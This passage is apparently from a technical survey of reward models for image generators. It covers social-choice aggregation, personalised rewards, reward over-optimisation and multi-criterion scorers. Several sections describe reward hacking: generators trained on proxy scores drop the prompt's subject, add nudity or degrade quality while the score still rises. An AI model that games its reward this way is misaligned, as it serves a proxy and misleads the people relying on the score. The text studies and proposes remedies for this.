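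Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some reward can make almost any particular behaviour optimal. They still ask that the reward rank all behaviours correctly, because training in complex settings rarely reaches the optimum and the reward must therefore also compare imperfect agents.

### How training settles disagreements

Even if each person's preferences fit a single score, a group's may not. Reward models usually learn from many people's choices without data on who made each one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that Bradley–Terry training on such data ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

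Training raises an image's score when the image wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers it when the image wins less often. The scores stop changing when each image's average predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. The predicted rate rises with the image's score, so images with higher win rates end up with higher scores. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can give each image any score.

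Suppose 60% of raters rank three images X, Y, Z from best to worst, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Each rater gives two points to their first choice and one to their second.

| Image | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average win rate | Borda points per 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 120 |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 140 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 40 |

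A majority prefers X to each of the others, but Y wins the most comparisons overall. If we set Z's score to 0, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.24 for X and 1.55 for Y. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people will choose Y over X, when only 40% do. Best-of-three selection also returns Y.

A small change in data preparation reverses this. If the developer first reduces the votes on each pair to a majority label, X wins both of its contests and comes first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects do this, which amounts to using a different voting rule, Copeland's. It also describes proofs that a reward model with a restricted form can violate even unanimity, ranking one option above another that every rater prefers to it.

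The winner under Borda also depends on the other images in the set. Without Z, X beats Y by 60% to 40%. Adding Z, which everyone likes less than Y, puts Y ahead. Near-duplicates can also change the winner, as *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) explains. If the set contained four almost identical versions of X, each would win 54% of its comparisons and Y would win 52%, so X would lead again. This could easily happen, because generators often make several similar pictures for one prompt. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to options that resemble many others, but somebody has to decide how to measure similarity.

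Borda also rewards insincere voting. If the 60% pretended to like Y least, the totals would be X 120, Z 100 and Y 80, so their favourite, X, would win.

### Fair compromise or loss

Whether Y is the better choice depends on how strongly people feel, which their rankings don't record. If the 60% who prefer X value it at 1.0 and Y at 0.9, while the 40% who prefer Y value it at 1.0 and X at 0, then Y averages 0.94 and X 0.60. If the 60% instead value X at 1.0 and Y at 0.3, while the 40% value Y at 0.6 and X at 0.4, then X averages 0.76 and Y 0.42. The rankings are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from choices alone, even with unlimited data.

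If everyone has to get the same image, Y seems the fairer choice. It gives the majority their second choice instead of their first, whereas X would give the minority their last choice instead of their first. The usual criticism of Borda, which Halpern and colleagues repeat, is that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. That is a serious drawback for a generator meant to make art.

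Borda can also fail a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Training makes the chatbot mention the grants less, although the students who need them lose far more than the others gain. An image generator could similarly learn to make fewer high-contrast pictures if most raters find them slightly ugly but people with poor eyesight need them.

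Richer feedback captures more of what raters want. A model fitted to numerical marks by least squares learns the average mark, so strong feelings count for more, provided that raters use the scale in the same way. Halpern and colleagues also report that two comparisons per rater can, under some assumptions, reveal how preferences are distributed. With only one comparison per rater, an indifferent population looks the same as a population split evenly between strong opposing views.

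Raters' instructions can be hidden context too. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They used reward models trained on this data to score safe and harmful replies to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The model trained on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful reply higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness choices and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

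They then trained a model to predict a spread of possible scores for each reply, and judged replies by a value near the bottom of the spread. This penalises replies that one group of raters would like and another would reject. The method cut the rate to 13.4%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined model. VisionReward's training pairs also mix raters who had instructions about harm with raters who didn't, so the same method might help there.

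### Criteria in place of voters

Combining criteria resembles combining voters, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 applies to both. Let each criterion rank at least three images, and look for a rule that turns these rankings into one complete and transitive ranking. We might ask four things of the rule:

- It works for any set of rankings.
- If every criterion ranks X above Y, so does the rule.
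- Its order of X and Y depends only on how the criteria rank those two images.
- No single criterion always gets its way.

Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all four conditions. The Borda count violates the third, as the example with image Z showed, and majority voting among criteria can produce cycles.

Arrow's theorem means that rankings alone can't supply a combined score. It doesn't rule out a weighted sum, which also uses the size of each difference. But the economist Amartya Sen showed that knowing the sizes within each criterion isn't enough unless we can also compare them across criteria. For images, that means deciding how much prompt fidelity, for example, a given gain in aesthetics is worth.

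Strict priority avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem in another way, by making safety what Arrow called a dictator. A dictator would be intolerable among citizens but may be acceptable among criteria, because nobody is wronged when safety takes precedence over beauty.

### How much people differ

People disagree a good deal about how harmful an image is. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, to rate the harmfulness of 1,000 images shown with their prompts. Each image got at least 20 ratings. Agreement between raters was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The team chose images that had divided earlier raters, so agreement on ordinary images is probably higher.

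Demographic groups differed only slightly in their harm scores. The probability that a randomly chosen woman gave a higher score than a randomly chosen man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest difference between ethnic groups was for Black raters compared with White raters, at 0.57. A rater's group therefore helps only a little in predicting their judgement, and a developer can't represent everyone by adding one score per group.

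Some newer reward models learn each user's taste. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, score images on 50 visual dimensions shared by all users, then fit a separate set of weights to each user's past choices by the Bradley–Terry method. The weights start from a common average, so users with few recorded choices still get sensible ones. For 631 Pick-a-Pic users, personal weights predicted 77.1% of held-out choices, compared with 69.5% for a single set of weights, which is about a quarter fewer errors. This may overstate the benefit if choices about the same prompt appeared in both the training and test data, since the weights could then reflect what a user was making that day.

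Bai and colleagues also used the personal scores to adjust the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Given a profile of each user's recorded choices, GPT-5.5 chose the personalised image over the ordinary one 63.0% of the time. PickScore, HPS, CLIP and the LAION aesthetic score did not consistently improve, which suggests the gain came from matching individual tastes. The users didn't judge the new images, though.

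Other evidence suggests a smaller benefit from personalisation. The personalised predictor in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) ranked pairs of images correctly for individual users 66.3% of the time, only two percentage points better than HPSv3, which gives an image the same score for every user. The two models also differ in other ways, so personalisation may not account for the whole difference. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) avoids separate training for each user by having one model write an explanation of the user's past choices and a second model use that explanation to judge new images.

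With personal rewards, the raters in the X, Y and Z example wouldn't need to compromise, because the 60% could have X and the 40% could have Y. This works for taste because one user's bright colours don't affect anyone else. A developer can let users set their own weights on aesthetics, but still needs a shared rule for images that harm people other than the user, even though raters disagree about where to draw the line.

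## What happens when a generator is trained hard on a combined score

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it agrees with people about which of two ordinary images is better. During training, though, the generator learns to produce whatever images score highest, including kinds that were rare in the test.

Suppose one in 10,000 of a generator's images has a flaw that makes a scorer wrongly give it the top mark, and the scorer ranks all the other images correctly. A test on 1,000 pairs would most likely find no errors. Best-of-four selection would return a flawed image for about one prompt in 2,500, but best-of-10,000 selection would return one for 63% of prompts. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring images more likely at every step, so the generator could end up producing almost only flawed images.

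Ordinary noise in the scores causes a milder problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings, on average,

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

points of quality. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. But quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise can't explain why pictures get worse. For that, the errors must grow on unusual images, or the score must leave out something that people value.

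### When a score leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of an incomplete reward. It makes five assumptions:

- People care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
- Raising any attribute uses up some of a limited budget.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The system's reward depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.
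- The system keeps improving until the reward is as high as it can go.

If this process settles, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the reward includes. That would raise the reward, so the process can't have settled.

For example, suppose a generator can achieve any non-negative scores for fidelity f, aesthetics a and safety s, as long as f² + a² + s² is at most 1. People value f + a + s, but the reward is only f + a.

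| Stage of training | Fidelity | Aesthetics | Safety | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| True value peaks | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 1.73 |
| End | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Training improves the generator at first, because the gains in fidelity and aesthetics outweigh the loss of safety. After overall quality peaks, the gains no longer make up for the lost safety, but the combined reward keeps rising.

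Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result. Suppose that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Then optimizing any incomplete reward eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided an attribute missing from the reward can fall low enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth raises two objections to this stronger theorem. First, real floors may not be low enough. A generator that started at 0.1 on fidelity and aesthetics and 0.99 on safety would have a true value of 1.19, so finishing at 1.41 would be an improvement. Second, the theorem applies only if things can get worse without limit, but an incomplete reward can do harm even when there is a limit.

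Neth proposes a simpler condition. If an attribute missing from the reward is above its lowest possible level today, and every possible state with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than today's, then full optimisation leaves people worse off than when they started. Safety plausibly meets this condition, since few people would swap today's generators for one whose every image was as harmful as possible, however beautiful.

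The assumption of a shared budget is harder to apply to images. A safe landscape needn't be uglier than an unsafe one, and if lowering safety doesn't raise the reward, training creates no pressure to lower it. But sometimes it does raise the reward, as when training to increase PickScore made people appear nude in ordinary pictures. The theorems also describe only where optimisation ends, so a developer can't use them to work out how many training steps are safe.

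### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues used language models to measure how quality changes during optimisation. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model's scores as the ground truth instead. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, optimised against the smaller models, and tracked the large model's score.

They measured optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

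log(probability under the new model / probability under the original)

over the new model's outputs. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n selection it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.6 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed two curves:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Best-of-n selection needs a very large n to reach that point. If quality peaked at n = 1,000, the gain would not disappear completely until about n = 50 billion, according to the formula. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results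 up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. Later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing the decline in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, so training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent it.

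More data helps less than developers might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which doubles the useful amount of drift but raises the best achievable gain by only 41%. These results are also for language models. If the law carries over to images, HPSv3's 1.17 million comparisons support only about 6% more drift than Pick-a-Pic's half a million.

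Image generators show the same divergence between reward and quality. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, using a text-reading program as the reward. Over 600 steps, text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but the GenEval score for showing the right objects fell from 0.63 to 0.52 and HPSv3 from 9.70 to 8.11. The pictures also became noisy, with blurred backgrounds.

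### Four faults and their remedies

A rising reward with worsening pictures can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Fault | Example | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong exchange rate | VisionReward makes the whole safety range worth 1/87 of the fidelity range | People agree with each separate score but not with the tradeoff | Change the weights |
| Wrong rule of aggregation | A sum lets beauty make up for severe harm | No set of weights gives the ranking people want | Use another rule, such as a threshold |
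| Mis-measured criterion | VQAScore's fidelity score shifts with a person's race | People disagree with the scorer about that criterion | Improve the scorer or optimise it less |
| Missing criterion | The LAION aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt | People object to something that no score measures | Add a scorer for it |

Harder training worsens different faults in the combined score in different ways. If every criterion is included and correctly measured but the weights are wrong, the generator becomes lopsided, scoring 0.99 on fidelity and 0.14 on aesthetics, for example, but those scores are still accurate. If a criterion is mis-measured, harder training can push the generator towards the images that the scorer gets wrong, and giving that scorer more weight makes the problem worse.

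Missing, mis-measured and wrongly weighted criteria are hard to separate in a single score learned from overall preferences, because its training data touches on nearly everything people notice. A useful test is to change one quality of an image and see how the score responds. If the score doesn't change, the criterion is effectively missing. If it moves the wrong way, the criterion is mis-measured, and if it moves the right way but too little, the criterion has too little weight relative to the others.

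### What four rewards did to one generator

Hong and colleagues compared four rewards by training Janus-Pro-1B on each for about 3,000 steps: the preference scorer HPS, the prompt-fidelity scorer GDino (the object detector), the prompt-fidelity scorer ORM, and a combination of HPS and GDino. They tracked eight scores during training, including those not used as rewards.

Each single reward mainly improved its own family of scores. Training on GDino or ORM raised the fidelity scores but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of image quality. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score, while object accuracy and consistency with the prompt fell. Its scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no steady improvement under any of the rewards.

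Training on HPS produced images with vivid, oversaturated colours, while GDino and ORM produced plain scenes centred on the requested objects. Combining HPS and GDino gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images still looked oversaturated.

All four runs produced structural artefacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 image pairs, each with one clean image and one with artefacts, and checked which image each scorer rated higher. The last column counts ties as half.

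| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

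HPS and GDino have similar accuracy for different reasons. HPS did no better than chance. GDino scored the clean image higher in 78% of the pairs where its scores differed, but it gave both images the same score in 71% of all pairs, so the generator receives no penalty for most artefacts.

ArtifactReward scores an image by the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts. The team refined the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labelled images, and left the model unchanged. If those images overlap with the test pairs, the 80% result is an overestimate.

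Better evidence comes from adding ArtifactReward to training and grading the results on WISE, where GPT-4o marks the images.

| Training reward | Realism without ArtifactReward | Realism with it | Aesthetics without it | Aesthetics with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.5760 | 0.6115 | 0.5470 |
| GDino | 0.4100 | 0.5550 | 0.4395 | 0.5065 |
| ORM | 0.4750 | 0.5600 | 0.5060 | 0.5095 |
| HPS + GDino | 0.4805 | 0.5765 | 0.5960 | 0.5210 |
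| T2I-R1 | 0.4945 | 0.5580 | 0.5675 | 0.5195 |

Realism rose in every run. Aesthetics fell, by 0.048 to 0.075, only in the three runs whose reward includes HPS (as T2I-R1's mix does). Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, some of the drop may not matter to a user who wants natural colours. How far the gain in realism should offset the rest depends on the weights, as the rankings by WiScore and by equal weights showed.

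Even without ArtifactReward, all the 1B runs beat the untrained generator on consistency, realism and aesthetics on this benchmark. For the larger Janus-Pro-7B, training on HPS alone raised aesthetics from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism to 0.661, though consistency stayed slightly below the untrained level.

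### Which fault caused what

The GDino and ORM pictures are plain because neither scorer measures beauty. Adding HPS to GDino supplied that measure, and aesthetics on WISE rose from 0.440 to 0.596.

HPS takes the prompt as an input, so it does account for fidelity. Object accuracy seems to have fallen under HPS because the score gives fidelity too little weight relative to colour, so vivid colour can make up for absent or misplaced objects. Adding GDino effectively raised the weight on fidelity, and consistency rose from 0.296 to 0.319. The images were still oversaturated, which suggests that HPS still dominated the combined score or that it mis-measures colour. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

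GDino and ORM mostly do not measure structural artefacts, as their tied scores show. The LAION predictor and MANIQA measure them wrongly, scoring the flawed image higher in about 60% of pairs. Reweighting the original rewards would therefore have done little to reduce artefacts, whereas adding a new scorer helped in every run.

Hong and colleagues didn't compare different ways of combining the same scores, so none of the results shows that the aggregation rule was wrong. Neither the rewards nor the WISE grades measured safety, so the experiment couldn't have detected a change in it.

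When a reward doesn't measure prompt fidelity, optimizing it can remove the subject of a picture altogether. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 to "generate an image of a fly" and used an existing method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), to raise the LAION aesthetic score. The result scored highly but contained no fly. The LAION predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so it couldn't penalize the missing fly. Like ReNO, DNO adjusts only the starting noise, so reward hacking doesn't require training. When Zhai and colleagues rewarded darkness instead, DNO turned a picture of a white cat almost completely black.

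### Limits on drift

The usual protection is a KL penalty, which charges the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. Training maximises

E[r] − β × KL(new generator, original generator),

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best solution, the new generator makes each image with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(r/β).

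Suppose the original generator makes a hacked image 1,000 times less often than a good one, but the hacked image gets a score one point higher. With β = 0.2, the extra point multiplies the hacked image's frequency relative to the good one by e⁵, or about 148, so it is still about seven times rarer. If β is lowered to 0.1, the multiplier rises to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the hacked image becomes about 22 times as common as the good one.

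The KL penalty also discourages rare images that really are better, because it depends only on how unusual an image is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a system would do no harm if it kept every unrewarded attribute at its starting level. A KL penalty is a crude version of this for developers who can't list those attributes.

To measure the side effects, He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. In the table, diversity is the average difference between images made for the same prompt.

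| Version | GenEval | HPSv3 | Aesthetic score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.63 | 9.70 | 5.07 | 21.84 |
| Trained without a KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 4.91 | 15.91 |
| Trained with a KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 0.81 | 10.17 | 5.15 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 5.09 | 24.95 |

The penalty kept quality and diversity close to or above their original levels but removed 0.13 of the 0.31 gain in GenEval. A strong penalty can also stop a generator from learning something new. The team trained versions on prompts for one to nine objects, then tested them on prompts for ten. The original generator succeeded 1% of the time, and a version trained without a penalty succeeded 28% of the time. A strong penalty (β = 0.04) lowered that to 9%, while a light one (β = 0.01) lowered it only to 27%.

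GARDO, the team's method, applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images that the training reward ranks much higher than two other scorers do. It also periodically replaces the original generator with the current one as the reference point. This recovers the full gain in GenEval, though HPSv3 still ends slightly below its starting level. The method depends on the other scorers not sharing the reward's mistakes.

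Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked no better than early stopping. The penalty limited drift, but at any given amount of drift, the true score was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) criticizes early stopping in image training because it ends the run before the collapse without removing the causes. Developers also need a separate way to detect the decline, because the reward they are training on won't show it.

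A penalty's effect also depends on what it measures. DNO limits changes to the starting noise, but Zhai and colleagues show that a tiny change in noise can produce a very different picture. MIRA instead penalises an estimate of how far the distribution of finished images has moved. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's 80% of the time when both methods raised the aesthetic score, even though MIRA's scores were lower. On the larger SDXL generator, with HPSv2 as the reward, the figure was only 56%. This may be because HPSv2 takes the prompt into account, which leaves less for the penalty to fix, but the generator and prompts also differed.

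### Losses of diversity and safety

Diversity is a property of a set of images, so a score for single images can't include it. Without a penalty, the generator can most reliably maximise such a score by making the top-scoring picture every time. Diversity fell by 27% in He and colleagues' GenEval run without a penalty. GARDO counters this by giving an above-average image more credit the more it differs from its nearest neighbour in the same batch. Below-average images get no bonus, so the generator isn't rewarded for making bad pictures that are merely unusual. *PAST* (2026) still describes reward hacking in image generators as unresolved, and lists uniform patterns and lost detail among its effects.

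The evidence on safety is less direct. Kumar and colleagues point out that if training includes unsafe prompts, a reward for quality and prompt fidelity pushes the generator towards unsafe images. This follows from what the reward measures, but they didn't train a generator on an ordinary reward and compare its safety before and after. The PickScore experiment found more flagged images as the score rose, but it adjusted the starting noise instead of retraining the generator.

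Further training can also weaken existing safety measures. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) edited image generators to remove unsafe content and then fine-tuned them without a reward. Of the 43 FLUX images that counted as safe after the edit, 12 moved to another category after fine-tuning. The sample is small, and not all 12 necessarily became unsafe. Reward training also changes a generator's parameters, so developers have reason to repeat their safety tests afterwards.

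Safety scores can be incomplete in the same way as other rewards. In one of Kumar and colleagues' runs, the reward only pushed images away from descriptions of nudity. Detections of exposed body parts on a standard set of risky prompts fell from 646 to 15, but the share of images flagged for harassment rose from 37.5% to 39.6%, and for illegal activity from 40.0% to 40.4%. A version that also steered images towards safe descriptions allowed slightly more nudity (31 detections) but cut harassment to 25.1% and illegal activity to 26.0%. Training for safety can also sharply reduce prompt fidelity. When the team used a wide range of safety descriptions as fixed targets, GenEval accuracy fell from 42.1% for the original generator to 10.8%.

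## Reward models that score each criterion separately

He and colleagues could tell that training for legible text had damaged their generator because they also tracked GenEval and HPSv3, which weren't in the reward. A reward model that returns only an overall score doesn't show such damage. A multi-head reward model has a separate output, or head, for each criterion, so a developer can see which scores rise or fall during training.

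In the usual design, a shared network turns the image and its prompt into a long list of numbers, h, and each head takes its own weighted sum of that list:

sₖ = vₖ · h + bₖ,

where k is the criterion, vₖ holds the head's weights and bₖ is a constant. Raters mark each image on every criterion, and training minimises the sum of

cₖ (sₖ − yₖ)²

over all the criteria, where yₖ is the raters' mark and cₖ sets how much an error on criterion k counts. If raters chose between images instead of marking them, each head gets its own Bradley–Terry loss. A missing mark simply drops out of the sum, so a team can combine datasets that cover different criteria.

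The constants cₖ affect how accurately the network learns each criterion, not how much each score counts in the reward. The developer chooses those weights afterwards and can change them without new labels. Bai and colleagues, for example, produced artificial preference data by standardising five scores, adding them with a set of weights, and labelling the image with the higher total as preferred.

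The rules can also differ between prompts. For Qwen-Image-2.0, Xu and colleagues sort prompts into categories and give each category its own weights, with more weight on the portrait score for portraits and more on alignment for typography. *WeLM-Image* labels each prompt in advance by whether text could reasonably appear in the picture, and penalises any visible text when it couldn't. *Learning What Matters* (2026) describes a model that picks the most relevant of 21 criteria for each input and sets their weights itself. That model scores written answers about images. Because it learns from preference data, its weights could go wrong in the same way as VisionReward's.

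Some teams add an overall score to the separate ones. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) scores alignment, aesthetics, visual quality and style separately, with different aesthetic standards for designs and photographs, and then adds a general preference scorer trained on choices between images. This may make the reward more stable, but it also reintroduces a mixture of criteria in unknown proportions.

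### The first per-criterion scorers

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, had three annotators rate each of about 18,000 Pick-a-Pic images for plausibility (freedom from visual flaws), prompt fidelity, aesthetics and overall quality. The annotators also marked the flawed spots in each image and the words in the prompt that the image didn't match. The team's model predicts the four scores, the mismatched words and a heatmap of likely flaws.

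On test images, the predicted scores correlated with the annotators' marks at 0.67 for plausibility, 0.61 for aesthetics and 0.49 for prompt fidelity. PickScore's correlation with the plausibility marks was 0.01, although it was trained on the same collection of images. A developer relying on PickScore would have had almost no information about malformed hands or floating lamps.

Liang and colleagues then used the plausibility score to choose training images for Muse, a Google generator. On 100 new prompts, six people found the retrained version's images more plausible 52% of the time and less plausible 17%. The comparison covered only plausibility, so it can't show whether fidelity or aesthetics got worse. They also used the heatmap to have Muse repaint only the flawed region of an image.

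*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS), built from 918,315 image pairs. Three annotators rated both images in each pair on aesthetics, detail, prompt fidelity and overall quality. MPS has a single output, which scores whichever criterion the developer specifies.

It does this with a condition mask. A short list of words stands for each criterion, such as "light", "color" and "clarity" for aesthetics, or "quantity" and "position" for prompt fidelity. The model compares these words with each word of the prompt and hides the prompt words that aren't similar enough. It then computes the score from the image and the remaining words. The table shows how often several scorers agreed with the annotators about which image was better.

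| Scorer | Overall | Aesthetics | Prompt fidelity | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 62.9% | 82.9% | 69.4% | 60.3% |
| CLIP | 63.7% | 68.1% | 82.7% | 61.7% |
| PickScore | 69.5% | 71.0% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| MPS without the mask | 74.1% | 71.8% | 73.0% | 58.8% |
| A separate model for each criterion | 73.5% | 80.5% | 79.7% | 76.8% |
| MPS | 74.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.2% |

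Without the mask, the model has no input specifying which criterion to score, so it returns one number for all of them. Its accuracy on overall preference hardly changes, but its accuracy on detail drops from 85.2% to 58.8%. A test of overall preference alone would miss nearly all of the mask's benefit. The LAION predictor comes within about a percentage point of MPS on aesthetics, as does CLIP on prompt fidelity, so a developer who needs only those two criteria could get similar accuracy from these older scorers.

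### Newer designs

*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does not use a separate reward model. It starts from a problem with DPO. If people preferred the first of two images overall but the second was better looking, DPO makes everything about the first image more likely, including its worse appearance.

Their method, MCDPO, gives the generator an extra input: a list of which criteria an image wins, loses or ties on. The five entries are the human choice, PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP and the LAION aesthetic score. As in DPO, the generator's own probabilities define a reward, which now depends on the list:

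r = β log [ p(image | prompt, list) / p₀(image | prompt) ],

where p₀ is the original generator and β is a constant. If the list says "loses on aesthetics, wins on CLIP", training raises this reward for the image that fits that description. With the opposite list, it raises the reward for the other image. To make a picture, the user can then ask for a win on every criterion or only on some.

The rewards agreed with the aesthetic labels 66.2% of the time, with PickScore's 61.7%, with CLIP's 59.4%, with the human choice 58.7% and with HPSv2's 55.0%. These figures are low compared with those for MPS, and guessing would give 50%, but the generator still improved a good deal. When people ranked images from five versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 100 prompts, they put MCDPO first 46.5% of the time and the next best method first 13.1% of the time.

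The next table shows how well a user can control each criterion. Each figure is the share of prompts on which MCDPO's image scored higher than the original generator's.

| What the user asks for | LAION aesthetic score | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| A win on everything | 91.8% | 57.6% |
| Aesthetics only | 95.8% | 49.3% |
| CLIP only | 76.5% | 59.0% |
| HPSv2 only | 79.5% | 59.0% |
| A win on everything, but aesthetics only in the second half of denoising | 90.6% | 59.6% |

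Jang and colleagues conclude that the model has separated the criteria. That seems right for aesthetics, but less so for prompt fidelity. Asking for a high CLIP score alone raises that score by only 1.4 points, and asking for a high HPSv2 score raises it by the same amount. Delaying the request for aesthetics until halfway through denoising worked better. A picture's layout forms early and its fine detail later, so the delay gave the best CLIP score with little loss in aesthetic score.

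*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) returned to a separate reward model, which scores alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. For each criterion, it assigns a probability to every mark from 1 to 5 and takes the weighted average, so two images worth 3.8 and 4.2 don't both come out as 4. A large model reasons in writing about each image before marking it, and a smaller one learns to reproduce the marks without the reasoning. The small model agreed with people about which image was better 88.6% of the time, and 98.0% when the human marks differed by more than half a point. These figures pool the four criteria, so strong agreement on some could mask weak agreement on another.

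When a generator was trained with the small reward model, all four scores rose over 10,000 steps, with realism and aesthetics rising fastest. On 400 prompts, the share of annotators' verdicts favoring the new images was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share against them. However, the annotators judged each image as a whole, so the gains on the four separate criteria were measured only by the reward model itself.

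*Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) reports accuracy for each criterion. Its judge model was trained on more than 130,000 images marked by 80 annotators from art academies. For English prompts, the judge's rankings of generators correlated with expert rankings at 0.90 for aesthetics, 0.89 for quality and 0.86 for alignment. Ranking generators is easier than ranking single images, because random errors average out over many images. The judge may therefore be much less reliable for the single-image comparisons that training depends on.

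VisionReward is the only per-criterion model described here that has a safety head. With the others, a developer who wants a safety score has to add a separate classifier, such as ShieldGemma 2.

### Whether the heads measure different things

A head named for one criterion may also measure others. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more strongly correlated than seemed plausible. He called this the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every separate rating. Similarly, a rater may judge a beautiful image to be more faithful to its prompt than it is.

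A halo changes the exchange rate between criteria. Let F be an image's real fidelity and A its real aesthetic quality, and suppose raters' fidelity marks equal F + 0.5A. An accurate fidelity head will learn F + 0.5A too. If the developer adds the two heads with equal weights, the total is

(F + 0.5A) + A = F + 1.5A,

so a unit of beauty is worth one and a half units of fidelity. In the earlier example where f² + a² = 1, training on this total would leave the generator at 0.55 on fidelity and 0.83 on aesthetics, instead of 0.71 on both. Hiring more raters wouldn't help if they all share the halo.

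The MPS results hint at this overlap between aesthetics and fidelity. The LAION predictor does not take the prompt as input, yet 69.4% of the time it scored higher the image that annotators called more faithful. The overlap may arise partly because the annotators rated every criterion on one form. But 80% of the pairs came from two different generators, and a better generator tends to make pictures that are both prettier and more faithful, which alone could produce the overlap.

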